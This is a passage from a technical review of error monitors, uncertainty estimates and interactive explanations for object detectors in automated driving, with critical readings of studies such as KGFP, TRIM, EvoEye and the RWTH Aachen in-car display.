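Zimmermann and colleagues tested KGFP on 2,693 COCO photographs with 10,777 people. Its AUROC for predicting a missed person was 0.929. They also adapted three methods for detecting OOD inputs, including nearest neighbours, and these had AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than guessing. The comparison gives KGFP an advantage because it learned from labelled misses, while the OOD methods learned only from images without a miss. A simpler monitor that learned from the same labels but used only DINO's features also did much worse than KGFP on the paper's main measure.

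That measure is person recall among accepted images (those without a warning), the percentage of people in those images whom the detector finds. Suppose a set of images shows 100 people and the detector finds 64. If the monitor rejects images showing 50 of these people, including 22 the detector found, the detector has found 42 of the 50 people in the remaining images. Person recall rises from 64% to 84%, although the detector has found nobody new. The measure also doesn't show how many images a car would have to treat as unsafe.

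Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs and kept it for the six unfamiliar styles. The table gives person recall in percent:

| Images | No monitor | Nearest neighbours | KGFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3 | 65.1 | 84.5 |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| Crafts and toys | 31.5 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| Paintings | 29.7 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
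| Sketches | 24.9 | 32.7 | 29.5 |
| Cartoons | 13.2 | 14.3 | 19.3 |
| Tattoos | 9.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Average of the six styles | 29.1 | 32.8 | 34.2 |

KGFP adds 20 points on ordinary photographs but only about 5 on the other images. The paper's conclusion claims a person recall of 85% on both familiar and novel images, which its results contradict. KGFP's average AUROC on the six styles was 0.803, so it still ranked unsafe images above safe ones fairly often. But the old threshold accepted too many images in which the detector had missed people, and this seems to have been the larger problem.

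Of these conditions, a car is likely to meet only rain, snow and fog, where KGFP's gain was 5.3 points. None of the tests used a driving dataset. The monitor also learned from YOLOv8's errors on photographs used to train YOLOv8, and these errors may not represent those it makes on other images. Running DINO alongside the detector takes substantial extra computation, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave measuring the delay to future work.

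### TRIM: following a LiDAR detector over several frames

LFA and KGFP assess one image at a time, but a pedestrian may disappear gradually behind a van. TRIM checks for such gradual changes in the internal values of a LiDAR detector. It records the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of every feature map in two early blocks of the detector, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network then uses these numbers from the latest four frames, which span 1.5 seconds, to estimate whether the detector has missed an object in the current frame.

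The test used 150 nuScenes scenes held out from training. The detector missed at least one relevant object in 15.25% of their 6,019 labelled frames.

| Signal | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance to the nearest error-free frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| TRIM with one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| TRIM with four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The signal based on low confidence did worse than guessing. It uses the highest confidence score in the frame, and frames with errors tend to contain more objects, so at least one object is likely to score high. Following several frames was only slightly better than using one. At 95% recall, only about 18% of TRIM's warnings would be correct, little better than the 15% for a monitor that warned about every frame. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend TRIM as a supplement to other evidence, not as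 a standalone alarm.

They also trained a version to predict misses in later frames. Its AUROC was 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.687 for 1.5 seconds ahead, close to the 0.692 of the matching version for the current frame. This doesn't establish that TRIM can warn before a miss begins, because an object the detector misses now will often still be missed a second later, so a monitor can predict the later miss by detecting the current one.

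The choice of layers had more effect than the number of frames. The two early blocks gave the best results, and adding a later layer lowered the AUROC to 0.692. *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, 2024) had also found early layers useful, in tests on KITTI and nuScenes with two LiDAR detectors.

TRIM has results for only one detector and one dataset. Its label is also lenient, because a detection 2.5 metres from a pedestrian counts as finding her, even if it places her on the pavement when she is in the road.

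### Estimating performance without labels

An engineer with unlabelled images from the road can't calculate any of these results, but may still want to know whether a new detector would do better there than the old one. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing how stable the two detectors' boxes are. Each detector is run on nine slightly altered versions of an image, for example with more blur or less contrast. The alterations don't move any objects, so the boxes should stay where they are.

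For every pair of versions, the method matches the boxes one to one, replaces any IoU of 0.5 or less with zero, and averages the IoU of the matched boxes. The Cumulative Consensus Score (CCS) is the average over all pairs of versions. In the paper's example with three versions, the detector draws two boxes in versions 1 and 2 but only one in version 3:

| Versions | IoU of matched boxes | Average |
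|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.56 and 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.47, replaced with 0 | 0 |

The CCS is (0.58 + 0.59 + 0) / 3 = 0.39. The box that disappears in version 3 is not penalized in the comparison with version 2, because the average includes only matched boxes. An object that the detector misses in all nine versions also has no effect. An empty road gets a score of 0 if the detector correctly draws no boxes.

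Manoharan and colleagues trained pairs of detectors to find cars and lorries in general photographs and compared them on 1,000 KITTI street images. For each image, they checked whether the detector with the higher CCS also had the higher F1 score. In their main comparison, the two measures agreed on 95.4% of images, but only 130 images were counted. They excluded the other 870 because the detectors' scores were too close on one or both measures. With a more lenient rule for excluding images, agreement fell to 75%.

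Agreement with F1 was 91% and 89% for two other pairs of detectors. It was only 73% for a briefly trained detector and a fully trained one, although that comparison should be easy for a useful measure. Simpler signals did much worse in the main comparison. For example, the detectors' mean confidence agreed with F1 in only 55% of the remaining cases.

The evidence supports using CCS, with some caution, to compare two detectors over many images. It doesn't show that a low score identifies the frames in which a detector has missed something. The nine detector runs also take about a quarter of a second per image on a data-centre processor, which is too long for a check on every frame.

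### Judging a monitor by collisions

Many missed objects, such as a car parked behind a barrier, do no harm. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) judge their monitor by collisions rather than by missed objects. They ran Apollo, Baidu's complete driving system, in the CARLA simulator and labelled a frame unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds.

EvoEye reads the messages that pass between Apollo's modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. A small network estimates the risk of a collision from five frames, which span a quarter of a second. The researchers then ran six more hours of simulation on new traffic scenes, favouring variations of those in which EvoEye had made large errors, and retrained it.

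The tests covered a highway where other cars cut in and an intersection where no signal protects the car from crossing traffic. The baselines were time to collision, the safe-distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and a network for detecting unusual module messages. The researchers set each threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on separate validation runs.

| Monitor | Highway: precision | Highway: recall | Intersection: precision | Intersection: recall |
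|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 0% | 51% | 35% |
| RSS | 0% | 0% | 41% | 2% |
| Unusual messages | 6% | 11% | 33% | 23% |
| EvoEye, initial | 22% | 49% | 71% | 65% |
| EvoEye, after more training | 25% | 56% | 69% | 75% |

These results don't measure how well EvoEye finds detection errors. If the detector finds every car and the planner then steers into one, the frames before the crash count as unsafe. If the detector misses a pedestrian but the car still passes her safely, the frames count as safe. An investigator looking for the cause of a crash would still need to compare the detections with the real objects.

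Collision labels measure what matters to the people in and around the car, but collisions are so rare that researchers have to produce them in simulation. A third of the highway test runs and three-quarters of the intersection test runs ended in a collision. Only 3.8% of highway frames were unsafe, compared with 15.3% of intersection frames, which helps explain why EvoEye's warnings were right much less often on the highway.

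### Why most warnings can be false

Real driving would make errors rarer still. Suppose a camera records 10 frames per second, the detector misses a relevant object in 1% of them, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In one hour, it produces:

| Frames | Number | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| With a relevant miss | 360 | 324 |
| Without one | 35,640 | 1,782 |

Only 324 of the 2,106 warnings (about 15%) are correct. A driver who received all of them would get about 30 false warnings a minute. For half of the warnings to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%.

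The share of correct warnings depends heavily on how common errors are, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same:

| Frames with a relevant miss | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 15% | 76% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Precision measured on a test set with many errors is therefore a poor guide to precision on the road. This applies to LFA's tests on KITTI with DETR, where more than half of the frames seem to have contained a miss. Published monitors can also perform much worse than the example. At 90% recall, TRIM's false-alarm rate was 64%. If that rate stayed the same when only 1% of frames contained a miss, only 1.4% of its warnings would be correct.

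### Grouping frames into events

Missing an object in a single frame may be harmless, as in Salvi and colleagues' stopped-car scenario. A missed object often stays missed for many frames, and a driver would experience the resulting warnings as one alarm. Counting events instead of frames can therefore make sense.

Suppose the 360 frames with a miss form 36 events of one second each, and the other 3,564 seconds of the hour contain no relevant miss. A second counts as an alarm if the monitor warns in any of its ten frames. The result depends on whether the warnings cluster:

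| Warnings within a second | Events caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same in all ten frames | About 32 | About 178 | 15% |
| Independent in each frame | Nearly all 36 | About 1,430 | 2.5% |

If the warnings cluster, grouping reduces the driver's false alarms from 1,782 to 178, but the share of alarms that are correct stays at 15%. If the warnings are scattered, recall rises to almost 100% because the monitor has ten chances to catch each event, but it also has ten chances to raise a false alarm in every ordinary second.

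EvoEye's highway results show a similar effect. The initial version caught 49% of unsafe frames, but it caught all 25 collisions when Cheng and colleagues counted a run as detected after a single warning. Its precision on runs was 37%, so it also warned in about 42 of the 50 runs without a collision.

Grouping can count a lucky warning as a detection. By this count, RSS detected 3 of the 25 highway collisions, although all its warnings came on frames labelled safe. EvoEye may also benefit from this rule, since its median warning time on the highway was 4.2 seconds and only the last three seconds before a collision counted as unsafe. A stricter test would accept a warning only during the event or within a set time before it.

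An engineer can also require several warnings in a row. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a false warning, the probability of three in a row would be 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. In EvoEye's highway test, this requirement raised precision only from 37% to 39%, which suggests that most false warnings persisted across frames. At the intersection, precision rose from 79% to 84%, but the share of collisions caught fell from 99% to 92%.

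### Four tests that measure different things

Papers describe signals as "reliable" on the basis of tests that answer different questions:

| Test | What engineers check |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Do errors occur as often as the signal states? |
| OOD benchmark | Is the signal higher for unfamiliar inputs? |
| Faithfulness | Does the explanation identify what the detector relied on? |
| Error prediction | Is the signal higher where the detector was wrong? |

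A signal can be well calibrated but useless for predicting errors. A detector that gives every box the same confidence, equal to its overall precision, has no calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5. Conversely, a monitor that assigned a 2% risk to every frame with a miss and 1% to every other frame would have an AUROC of 1 but very poor calibration, because all the frames rated at 2% would contain a miss.

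A method can also score well on an OOD benchmark but predict errors poorly. Nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on Lee and colleagues' benchmark of unfamiliar objects, which has labelling problems of its own. In Zimmermann and colleagues' tests, a version of the same method reached only 0.543 at predicting missed people in COCO photographs. The detectors and other details differed, but the score was probably lower mainly because the detector missed these people in familiar kinds of pictures. On the six unfamiliar styles, where strangeness and errors are more likely to coincide, the method's average AUROC rose to 0.689.

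A monitor could also predict errors well but fail the OOD benchmark. If it had learned that the detector often misses people in crowds, it would correctly warn about a crowded street like those in the training data, but it might not warn about a deer on an empty road.

A faithful explanation may contain no sign that a detection is wrong. In Petsiuk and colleagues' test with coloured dots, the D-RISE map correctly marked the dot that caused a false "fire hydrant" box. A map for a real hydrant might highlight the same dot. An engineer who knows what a hydrant looks like can learn a lot from both maps, but a monitor couldn't tell the false detection from the correct one using the dot alone.

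Accurate warnings can also come with a doubtful explanation. Keser and Knoll use LFA's attention weights to show which stages of the detector matter most for predicting errors. For Faster R-CNN, the second stage had the largest weight on KITTI (0.50) and the third on BDD100K (0.67). When they gave all stages equal weight on KITTI, the AUROC fell only from 0.842 to 0.820. So on KITTI, most of LFA's ability to rank frames didn't depend on the learned weights, and its AUROC isn't enough to confirm that the weights explain its warnings. Testing that would require removing or altering one stage at a time and checking whether the predictions change as the weights imply.

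## Making the explanation interactive

Altering one part of a system and checking what changes is a good way to question an explanation. An interactive explanation gives the user controls for doing this. It lets the user change what the detector or the explanation method computes, instead of only looking at the result. For an object detector, six operations matter:

| What the user does | Example from the street scene |
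|---|---|
| Pick a detection | Select the car ahead to get a map for that box alone |
| Supply a missing box | Draw a box around the half-hidden pedestrian and get a map for it |
| Change a threshold | Lower the confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.2, so that her box (0.25) appears |
| Hide part of the image and rerun | Cover the van and check whether the detector finds her |
| Ask a question | Type "Why is there no box beside the van?" |
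| Correct an output | Change the deer's label from "cyclist" to "unknown obstacle" |

A display that only updates is not interactive, even if it shows new boxes and heatmaps many times a second, but it can still be useful. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes a test away from public roads in which the driver thought a traffic cone had made the car stop. The explanation on the dashboard suggested that the software had instead detected a stopped vehicle where there was none.

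The operations carry different risks in a moving car. Picking a detection changes only the explanation. Hiding the van changes the detector's input, so the software should do it on a copy of the image. Lowering the threshold or correcting a label can change what the planner receives, so a user's mistake could make the car brake or fail to brake.

### Intervenability

*Inferential Machine Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2025) uses a broader term, intervenability, which it defines as "the amenability of neural network decisions to human interventions". Its examples include changing an image to test what caused a decision, steering a network with prompts, and blurring test images. Under this definition, each of the thousands of masks that D-RISE applies to an image is an intervention, but D-RISE is interactive only if the user can choose what to mask or explain. Adversarial attacks also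 count as interventions, so intervenability isn't always desirable.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib say that human intervention aims to reduce uncertainty while the network is in use. But lower uncertainty is not enough. If a user covers the deer's antlers and the detector then labels the deer a cyclist with higher confidence, the uncertainty has fallen but the label is still wrong.

People can make a model's output worse by interacting with it. In one study, annotators placed points on images to show the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects, what to outline. They could see the IoU between the result and the correct outline, then add or remove points. Across about 200,000 prompts on 6,000 images, they tended to use too many points and to choose strategies that reduced performance. A person in a car would have no correct outline to compare with.

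*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) defines an intervention as unplanned human control that ends after a certain time or event, when the automated system takes over again. The interface must combine the ways of observing and acting that a successful intervention requires. A control that lowered the detector's threshold for ten seconds would fit this definition if it also showed the user the additional boxes, but retraining the detector would not.

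### What interaction adds for the user

*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) compared static explanations with three interactive kinds. The 24 participants looked at mock-up explanations for a network that identifies birds. Filtering let them hide less important parts of an explanation with a slider. Overlays linked places in the image to the names of bird parts. Counterfactuals let them edit the bird, for example by changing the colour of its wing, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

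Participants preferred overlays to static explanations, and 12 said that filtering made an explanation less overwhelming. Twelve participants found the counterfactuals overwhelming. Six menus with two options each gave 64 possible birds, and several parts of the explanation could change at once. In 61 of 72 trials, participants edited one feature at a time and reset it before trying the next. Six participants used the edits to work out what a confusing static explanation meant.

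The participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the four kinds of explanation. All the participants had an academic or research affiliation. They had about two minutes with each explanation, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.7 kilometres. Hiding parts of a street scene is similar to editing the bird, so it suits an engineer studying a recording better than someone in a moving car.

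### The RWTH Aachen system

Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University combined explanations with calibrated uncertainty and showed both on a screen in a research car (*Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, 2026). They started from CMT, a transformer-based detector that uses LiDAR and six cameras. It divides the sensor data into 56,400 pieces called tokens, 32,400 from the LiDAR and 4,000 from each camera.

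In CMT, the query for each possible object collects information from the tokens through attention. An attention weight states how strongly a query draws on a token. CMT computes these weights in six layers, each with eight parallel "heads", so every pair of query and token has 48 weights. The researchers average them:

a(q, s) = (1 / 48) Σ A(ℓ, h, q, s)

Here A is the weight between query q and token s in layer ℓ and head h. To map the whole scene, the software uses each token's highest average weight across the detections. If a group of LiDAR points has an average weight of 0.02 for the car ahead and 0.001 for the van, its value in the map is 0.02.

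The detector computes these weights anyway, so the map needs no masks or backward pass. But the software includes only the highest-scoring queries above a confidence threshold. If the half-hidden pedestrian's query falls below that threshold, it adds nothing to the map. DiL's objectness map may still have a bright patch at her position.

The system also calculates how much of the attention goes to each sensor:

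C_m = attention on the tokens of sensor m / attention on all tokens

Both sums cover all the detections shown. Suppose the detector gives LiDAR 70% of its attention and the cameras 30% when detecting the car, and the reverse when detecting the pedestrian. Combined, each sensor type gets 50%, which hides the pedestrian detection's dependence on the cameras. A user who could select that detection alone would see the dependence. The split also depends on the number of tokens from each sensor type. LiDAR supplies 57% of the tokens, so it would get 57% of the attention if attention were spread evenly.

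To test whether a sensor determined the detection of one object, an engineer would have to remove that sensor's data and run the detector again, because a large share of attention does not prove it. CMT suits this test better than many detectors because the researchers hid all the LiDAR or all the camera data at random during training. This also increased CMT's lead over a reference detector in average score under ten kinds of data corruption from 0.9% to 7.2%, although the same training made two other detectors less robust.

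To estimate uncertainty, the researchers add an output layer that predicts a variance for each coordinate of the box's centre, trained with the kind of loss described earlier. The box's heading needs a different distribution because angles wrap around, so 359 degrees and 1 degree are only two degrees apart. For the heading, they use the von Mises distribution, a bell-shaped curve on a circle.

### Masking tests and calibration

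Beemelmanns and colleagues ran a deletion test on the maps by masking camera pixels and LiDAR points, starting with the most important regions. They also ran it in reverse, starting with the least important, in which case the detection score should stay high for longer. The score combines mAP with errors in properties such as position and size. The table gives the area under the score curve:

| Map | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) |
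|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.19 | 52.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.34 | 60.45 |
| Attention, maximum over layers | 12.89 | 65.52 |
| Attention, average over layers and heads | 12.22 | 65.65 |
| Attention, last layer only | 11.21 | 64.61 |

All three attention maps did better than Grad-CAM in both tests. The last layer alone did better than the average when the important regions were removed first, so the case for averaging depends on its small lead in the other test. The researchers left out D-RISE because it would have taken too long with so many images and LiDAR points.

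These tests mask the scene as a whole and measure the score for all objects. A map that covered every detected object would probably do well too, so the results don't show that the map for one pedestrian identifies what led to her box. Prabhushankar and AlRegib also point out that SHAPE, a variant of RISE, produces maps that people can't interpret, yet it scores higher than RISE on existing tests of this type. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that a user can learn anything from the map.

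Platt scaling reduced the detection expected calibration error from 11.6% to 1.0%, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.6%. Calibration also reduced the average gap between stated and actual coverage from 1.19 to 0.78 percentage points for the box's position, but only from 7.32 to 6.73 for its heading. None of these corrections changed the detector's accuracy.

The researchers fitted the corrections on 30% of the nuScenes validation data and tested them on the rest, so the low error applies to similar street scenes. Corrupted data would probably raise the error, as some of the same researchers found in *Query2Uncertainty*.

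### The interface in the car

The car's screen shows the detections with their uncertainty and overlays the attention map on a three-dimensional view of the scene. It also shows a model card and a data card, two documents that describe the detector's intended use, training data and known limitations. On a high-end desktop graphics card, the detector takes 24.4 milliseconds per run on average, and 99% of runs finish within 28.8 milliseconds.

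The version in the car uses only LiDAR. Beemelmanns and colleagues switched off the cameras to avoid synchronising and calibrating them with limited training data. With one LiDAR grid as the only input, LiDAR's sensor contribution would always be 100%. They retrained and recalibrated this version on their own data but give no accuracy, calibration or masking results for it. The figures above come from the version with cameras.

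The paper reports no user tests, so it's unknown whether the display helps anyone notice an error. The system also has no separate abnormality signal, so a clearly visible deer could get a "cyclist" box with a small predicted variance and no other warning.

By the definition above, this interface is an updating display. The paper describes no control that changes the explanation or the detections, though it proposes a more interactive interface, using a language model, as future work. The detector is fast enough that an engineer could hide the van's LiDAR points in a recording and get a new result in about 25 milliseconds, whereas D-RISE with 5,000 masks would take about two minutes.

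### Other tools from the AITHENA project

The RWTH Aachen system received funding from AITHENA, a European project on explainable AI for automated driving. *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development* (Aranjuelo, Arnautovic and colleagues, 2025) describes several other tools from the project, one of which is interactive.

The University of Wuppertal extended D-RISE to a multi-camera detector and built a web demonstrator for it. Users can draw an object into the picture or mask part of the picture, then see how the detector's predictions change. For the street scene, a user could cover the van to see whether the pedestrian's box appears, or draw a second deer to see what label it gets. The demonstrator works only with cameras. It was slow in mid-2025 because it had no graphics processor, and the background can influence its saliency maps.

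OCCUQ, another AITHENA tool, supplies the abnormality signal that the car's interface lacks. It divides the space around the car into small blocks and predicts what occupies each one. It also compares each block's features with those from training and reports high uncertainty where they are unusual. Because it scores blocks of space instead of boxes, it could in principle mark the deer's position even if no detector drew a box there. However, the tests used damaged camera images, not unfamiliar animals. Aranjuelo and colleagues also list as a weakness that OCCUQ doesn't explain why it is uncertain.

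A third tool, from the engineering company IDIADA, explains how a tracker combines radar and camera detections. The tracker predicts an object's position and compares each sensor's measurement with the prediction. The conflict score is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by its expected variance. If the radar measurement is 0.5 metres from the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the camera measurement is 3 metres from it with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, the score is 1 + 4 = 5.

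The tool also shows how far each measurement moved the tracker's estimate, which measures influence more directly than a share of attention does. But a conflict doesn't always mean that a sensor is wrong. When the test car followed another car, the score exceeded 1 in 39% of frames, which the researchers attribute to the tracker's assumption that objects move at constant speed.

### Uncertainty about a driving decision

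*Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (Ling, Wan and colleagues, 2024) explains what the car should do, rather than explaining a box. Its model uses Faster R-CNN to find regions with objects and selects the most relevant ones. It then predicts which of four actions are possible (forward, stop, left and right) and which of 21 reasons apply, such as a green light or an obstacle.

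The model attaches uncertainty to every action and reason by counting evidence for and against it. With evidence e₁ for and e₂ against, the estimates are

probability = (e₁ + 1) / (e₁ + e₂ + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (e₁ + e₂ + 2)

If the evidence for "stop" is 3 and the evidence against it is 0, the probability is 4/5 = 0.8 and the uncertainty is 2/5 = 0.4. With 31 for and 7 against, the probability is again 0.8, but the uncertainty is only 2/40 = 0.05. A user who saw only the probability could not tell these cases apart.

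Ling and colleagues also use uncertainty in training, giving more weight to images on which the model is wrong or lacks evidence and less to images that seem too noisy to be useful. On 2,236 test images, the original model had an F1 score of 0.665 for actions and 0.452 for reasons. Adding evidence-based uncertainty raised these to 0.707 and 0.595, and the best version reached 0.727 and 0.603.

The best version found 67% of the correct reasons, up from 41%, but the precision of its reasons fell from 71% to 61%, so about four in ten of the reasons it gave were wrong according to the human labels. The paper also reports a precision of 27% for actions, which is incompatible with an F1 score of 0.727 under the usual definitions.

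The model predicts both the action and the reason as labels, so even a correct reason may not be what led to the action. The tests also don't measure whether high uncertainty coincides with errors. The researchers say the model isn't ready for use in a car, and they leave user input at critical moments to future work.

Later systems use parts of this idea. *PRIMEDrive-CoT* (2025) colours boxes by uncertainty, adds Grad-CAM maps and describes risks in words, such as a nearby pedestrian combined with sudden braking. It claims to support human input through active learning, in which people label selected examples for training. These labels would improve a later version of the model but would not correct a detection during the current drive.

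*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) uses high uncertainty to start an automated check by a reasoning program. In one experiment, the detector found none of the animals on the road because it had not learned that class, but its epistemic uncertainty was high when an animal was in front of the car. The software makes the correction without involving the user.

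### Where the systems fit in SafeX

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews explanation methods for driving and identifies five uses for them. Engineers can design a model that people can follow, imitate a model with a simpler one, monitor it in operation, add explanations to its output, or use explanations to validate it. The paper also proposes SafeX, a modular system that combines such methods to keep the AI safe and give users explanations.

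The RWTH Aachen system mainly adds explanations to the detector's output. Its uncertainty display could support monitoring, but the paper describes no alarm or automatic response. Ling and colleagues' model partly fits interpretable design because it selects objects before it chooses an action, but its list of reasons is an added explanation. The model uses uncertainty mainly to improve training. Neither system fully implements SafeX.

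Kuznietsov and colleagues also question how much human intervention a self-driving car needs. A driver who must be ready to take over needs some control, but the most automated cars have no driver. The researchers suggest that explanations that help people trust the car only as much as it deserves may matter more than letting them change its decisions. This argument applies to passengers, but an engineer with a recording still needs to change things to find out why the detector failed.

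### The street scene, operation by operation

The table shows which operations each system offers its users, going by the published descriptions:

| Operation | RWTH Aachen | Wuppertal demonstrator | Ling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a detection | Not described, but the attention weights would allow it | Not described | No |
| Supply a missing box | No | No, but users can draw an object | No |
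| Change a threshold | Not described | Not described | No |
| Hide part of the input and rerun | Only in the researchers' tests | Yes | No |
| Ask a question | Suggested for future work | No | No |
| Correct an output | No | No | User input suggested for future work |

For the car ahead, the RWTH Aachen screen would show a box, its uncertainty and the LiDAR points that received the most attention. Ling and colleagues' model might give "stop" as the action and an obstacle as the reason. Neither system would let a user test whether the van had influenced the result.

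The half-hidden pedestrian would have no box on the RWTH Aachen screen, and the user could not draw one or lower the threshold. Ling and colleagues' model also uses features of the whole image, so it might still output "stop", but it would not necessarily show her as the reason. In the Wuppertal demonstrator, the user could mask the van and run the detector again. An engineer who wanted a saliency map for her without changing the picture would need the version of D-RISE that accepts a hand-drawn box.

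If the detector labels the deer "cyclist", the user can only notice the mistake on the RWTH Aachen screen. Ling and colleagues' list of reasons includes obstacles, which would suit a deer better than a wrong class, but the user can't enter that reason. Masking the deer's legs in the Wuppertal demonstrator might show that they led to the "cyclist" label, but it wouldn't give the detector a better label.

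### Combining all four elements

In their 2023 tutorial on vehicle perception, AlRegib and Prabhushankar called for a network's predictions to come with abnormality scores, uncertainty scores and relevant explanations. They devoted one part of a later tutorial to human intervention (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2024). The abstract of *Robustness at Inference*, a related CVPR tutorial, states that people must be able to intervene when a network makes its decision.

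No published object detector for driving appears to combine explanation, uncertainty, a separate abnormality signal and user intervention. The RWTH Aachen system has explanation and uncertainty. AITHENA has produced examples of all four, but in separate tools that use different models.

Outside driving, *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) comes closer. It presents a model that detects defects in products, explains them through named concepts and lets a person correct those concepts. Detection improved as people corrected more concepts, and became almost perfect in most product categories. It got worse for transistors and toothbrushes, which had so few concepts that each correction had too much influence. Keser and colleagues' check for body parts also chooses a class from named concepts, so a similar control could let an engineer mark the pedestrian's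 legs as hidden instead of absent, if the network had learned that distinction.

Combining the four elements would also create a new problem. If a user covers the van with a grey rectangle, the rectangle itself may raise the abnormality signal and change the detector's uncertainty. The software could compare the result with runs that cover equally large parts of the background, which would help the user separate the effect of hiding the van from the effect of adding a rectangle.

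## What each kind of user can do with the signals

A display that helps an engineer may be useless to a driver. The engineer can spend an afternoon placing different rectangles over the parked van in a recording, while a driver at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second and can only brake, steer or let the car continue. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025) reviews the research and finds it still unclear how to adapt explanations to different users and levels of automation.

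An explanation is actionable for a user if it lets them choose a better action than they would have chosen without it, and if they have time to notice it, understand it and act on it. Even an accurate explanation is not actionable for someone who has only one option or who would have chosen the same action anyway.

Suppose the half-hidden pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With firm braking on a dry road (7 m/s²), the car needs about 14 metres to stop, so the driver must start braking within 1.9 seconds. If the driver takes 1 second to notice a warning and another 1.5 seconds to interpret a heatmap, the driver will brake too late. If a tone and an arrow replaced the heatmap and took only half a second to understand, the driver would have 0.4 seconds to spare.

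| User | Possible actions | Time | What helps | What helps little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Collect data, retrain, restrict where the car drives | Days to months | Saliency maps, uncertainty by type, abnormality, rules about conditions | Warnings without a recording |
| Safety assessor | Approve, refuse or limit operation | Weeks to months | Error rates, calibration, the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate | Single saliency maps |
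| Supervising driver | Brake, steer, take over | Seconds | A rare, early warning that shows where to look | Heatmaps, entropy values |
| Remote operator | Confirm or relabel an object | Seconds, or minutes if the car has stopped | A picture and position of the doubtful object | One score for the whole frame |
| Passenger | Ask the car to stop, call for help | Usually too short to prevent a crash | A brief reason for unusual behaviour | Uncertainty for every box |
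| Accident investigator | Find the cause, recommend changes | Months | Logged sensor data, detections and signals | Text generated after the event |

### Engineers, assessors and investigators

High epistemic uncertainty or a high abnormality signal around the deer gives an engineer a reason to collect pictures of animals. High aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to use a better sensor or a lower speed. If misses cluster in certain conditions, as in Salvi and colleagues' rule about city streets at night, the engineer can exclude those conditions until a new version does better. A saliency map can show what the new training images should contain. For example, if the detector relies on zebra crossings to find pedestrians, it needs pictures of people crossing elsewhere.

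False alarms take an engineer little time to dismiss. At five seconds per frame, an engineer could check the 2,106 warnings from the earlier one-hour example in about three hours and would find 324 frames with a relevant miss.

A safety assessor decides whether a car may drive itself, and in which conditions, and so needs to know how often errors go unnoticed. If the detector misses a relevant object in 1% of frames and the monitor catches 90% of these, 0.1% of all frames contain a miss without a warning. The assessor also needs to know who or what responds to the warnings, since a monitor doesn't make the car safer if its warnings have no effect. The assessor can't learn either of these things from saliency maps, however convincing they are.

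An accident investigator looks for the cause of one error. With the sensor data and the exact version of the detector, the investigator can draw a missing box and compute a map for it, or hide part of the scene and run the detector again. The investigator can also use logged signals to see what information the car had before a crash, such as the changing labels in the Tempe crash. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) notes that a car can record its actions, scenes and explanations for such investigations even if nobody needs them during the trip.

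Text that a model generates after the event is weaker evidence. In one of Atakishiyev and colleagues' examples, a model generated the explanation that a car was going straight because it was in the middle lane of a highway with no other vehicle in that lane. When asked why the car was making a U-turn, apparently in the same scene, the model produced the same reason. An investigator who asked a misleading question could receive a plausible justification for something the car never did.

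### Remote operators and passengers

A remote operator helps cars from a control centre, for example by confirming that a doubtful box contains a real object or by changing the deer's label from "cyclist" to "animal". The operator needs a picture of the object, its position and the detector's candidate labels. With only a single uncertainty score for the whole frame, the operator has to search the picture for the object. A bright patch outside the boxes in DiL's objectness map could narrow the search.

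The operator's answer has to arrive before the car reaches the object. At 50 km/h, an object 100 metres away leaves 7.2 seconds, and the connection and the operator's decision might take most of that. If the car slows to 20 km/h while it waits, it has 18 seconds. But if the detector confidently labels the deer a "cyclist" and no other signal rises, the car never sends the operator a request.

Passengers can do even less, since they may be able to ask the car to stop or call for help but can't correct a bounding box. Knowing that a van ahead has a class entropy of 0.8 bits doesn't help them decide what to do. A brief reason for an unexpected stop might help them decide whether to call someone. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite a study on real roads by Kim and colleagues, in which users preferred explanations in risky situations to a continuous stream of them.

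### Spoken explanations that reveal errors

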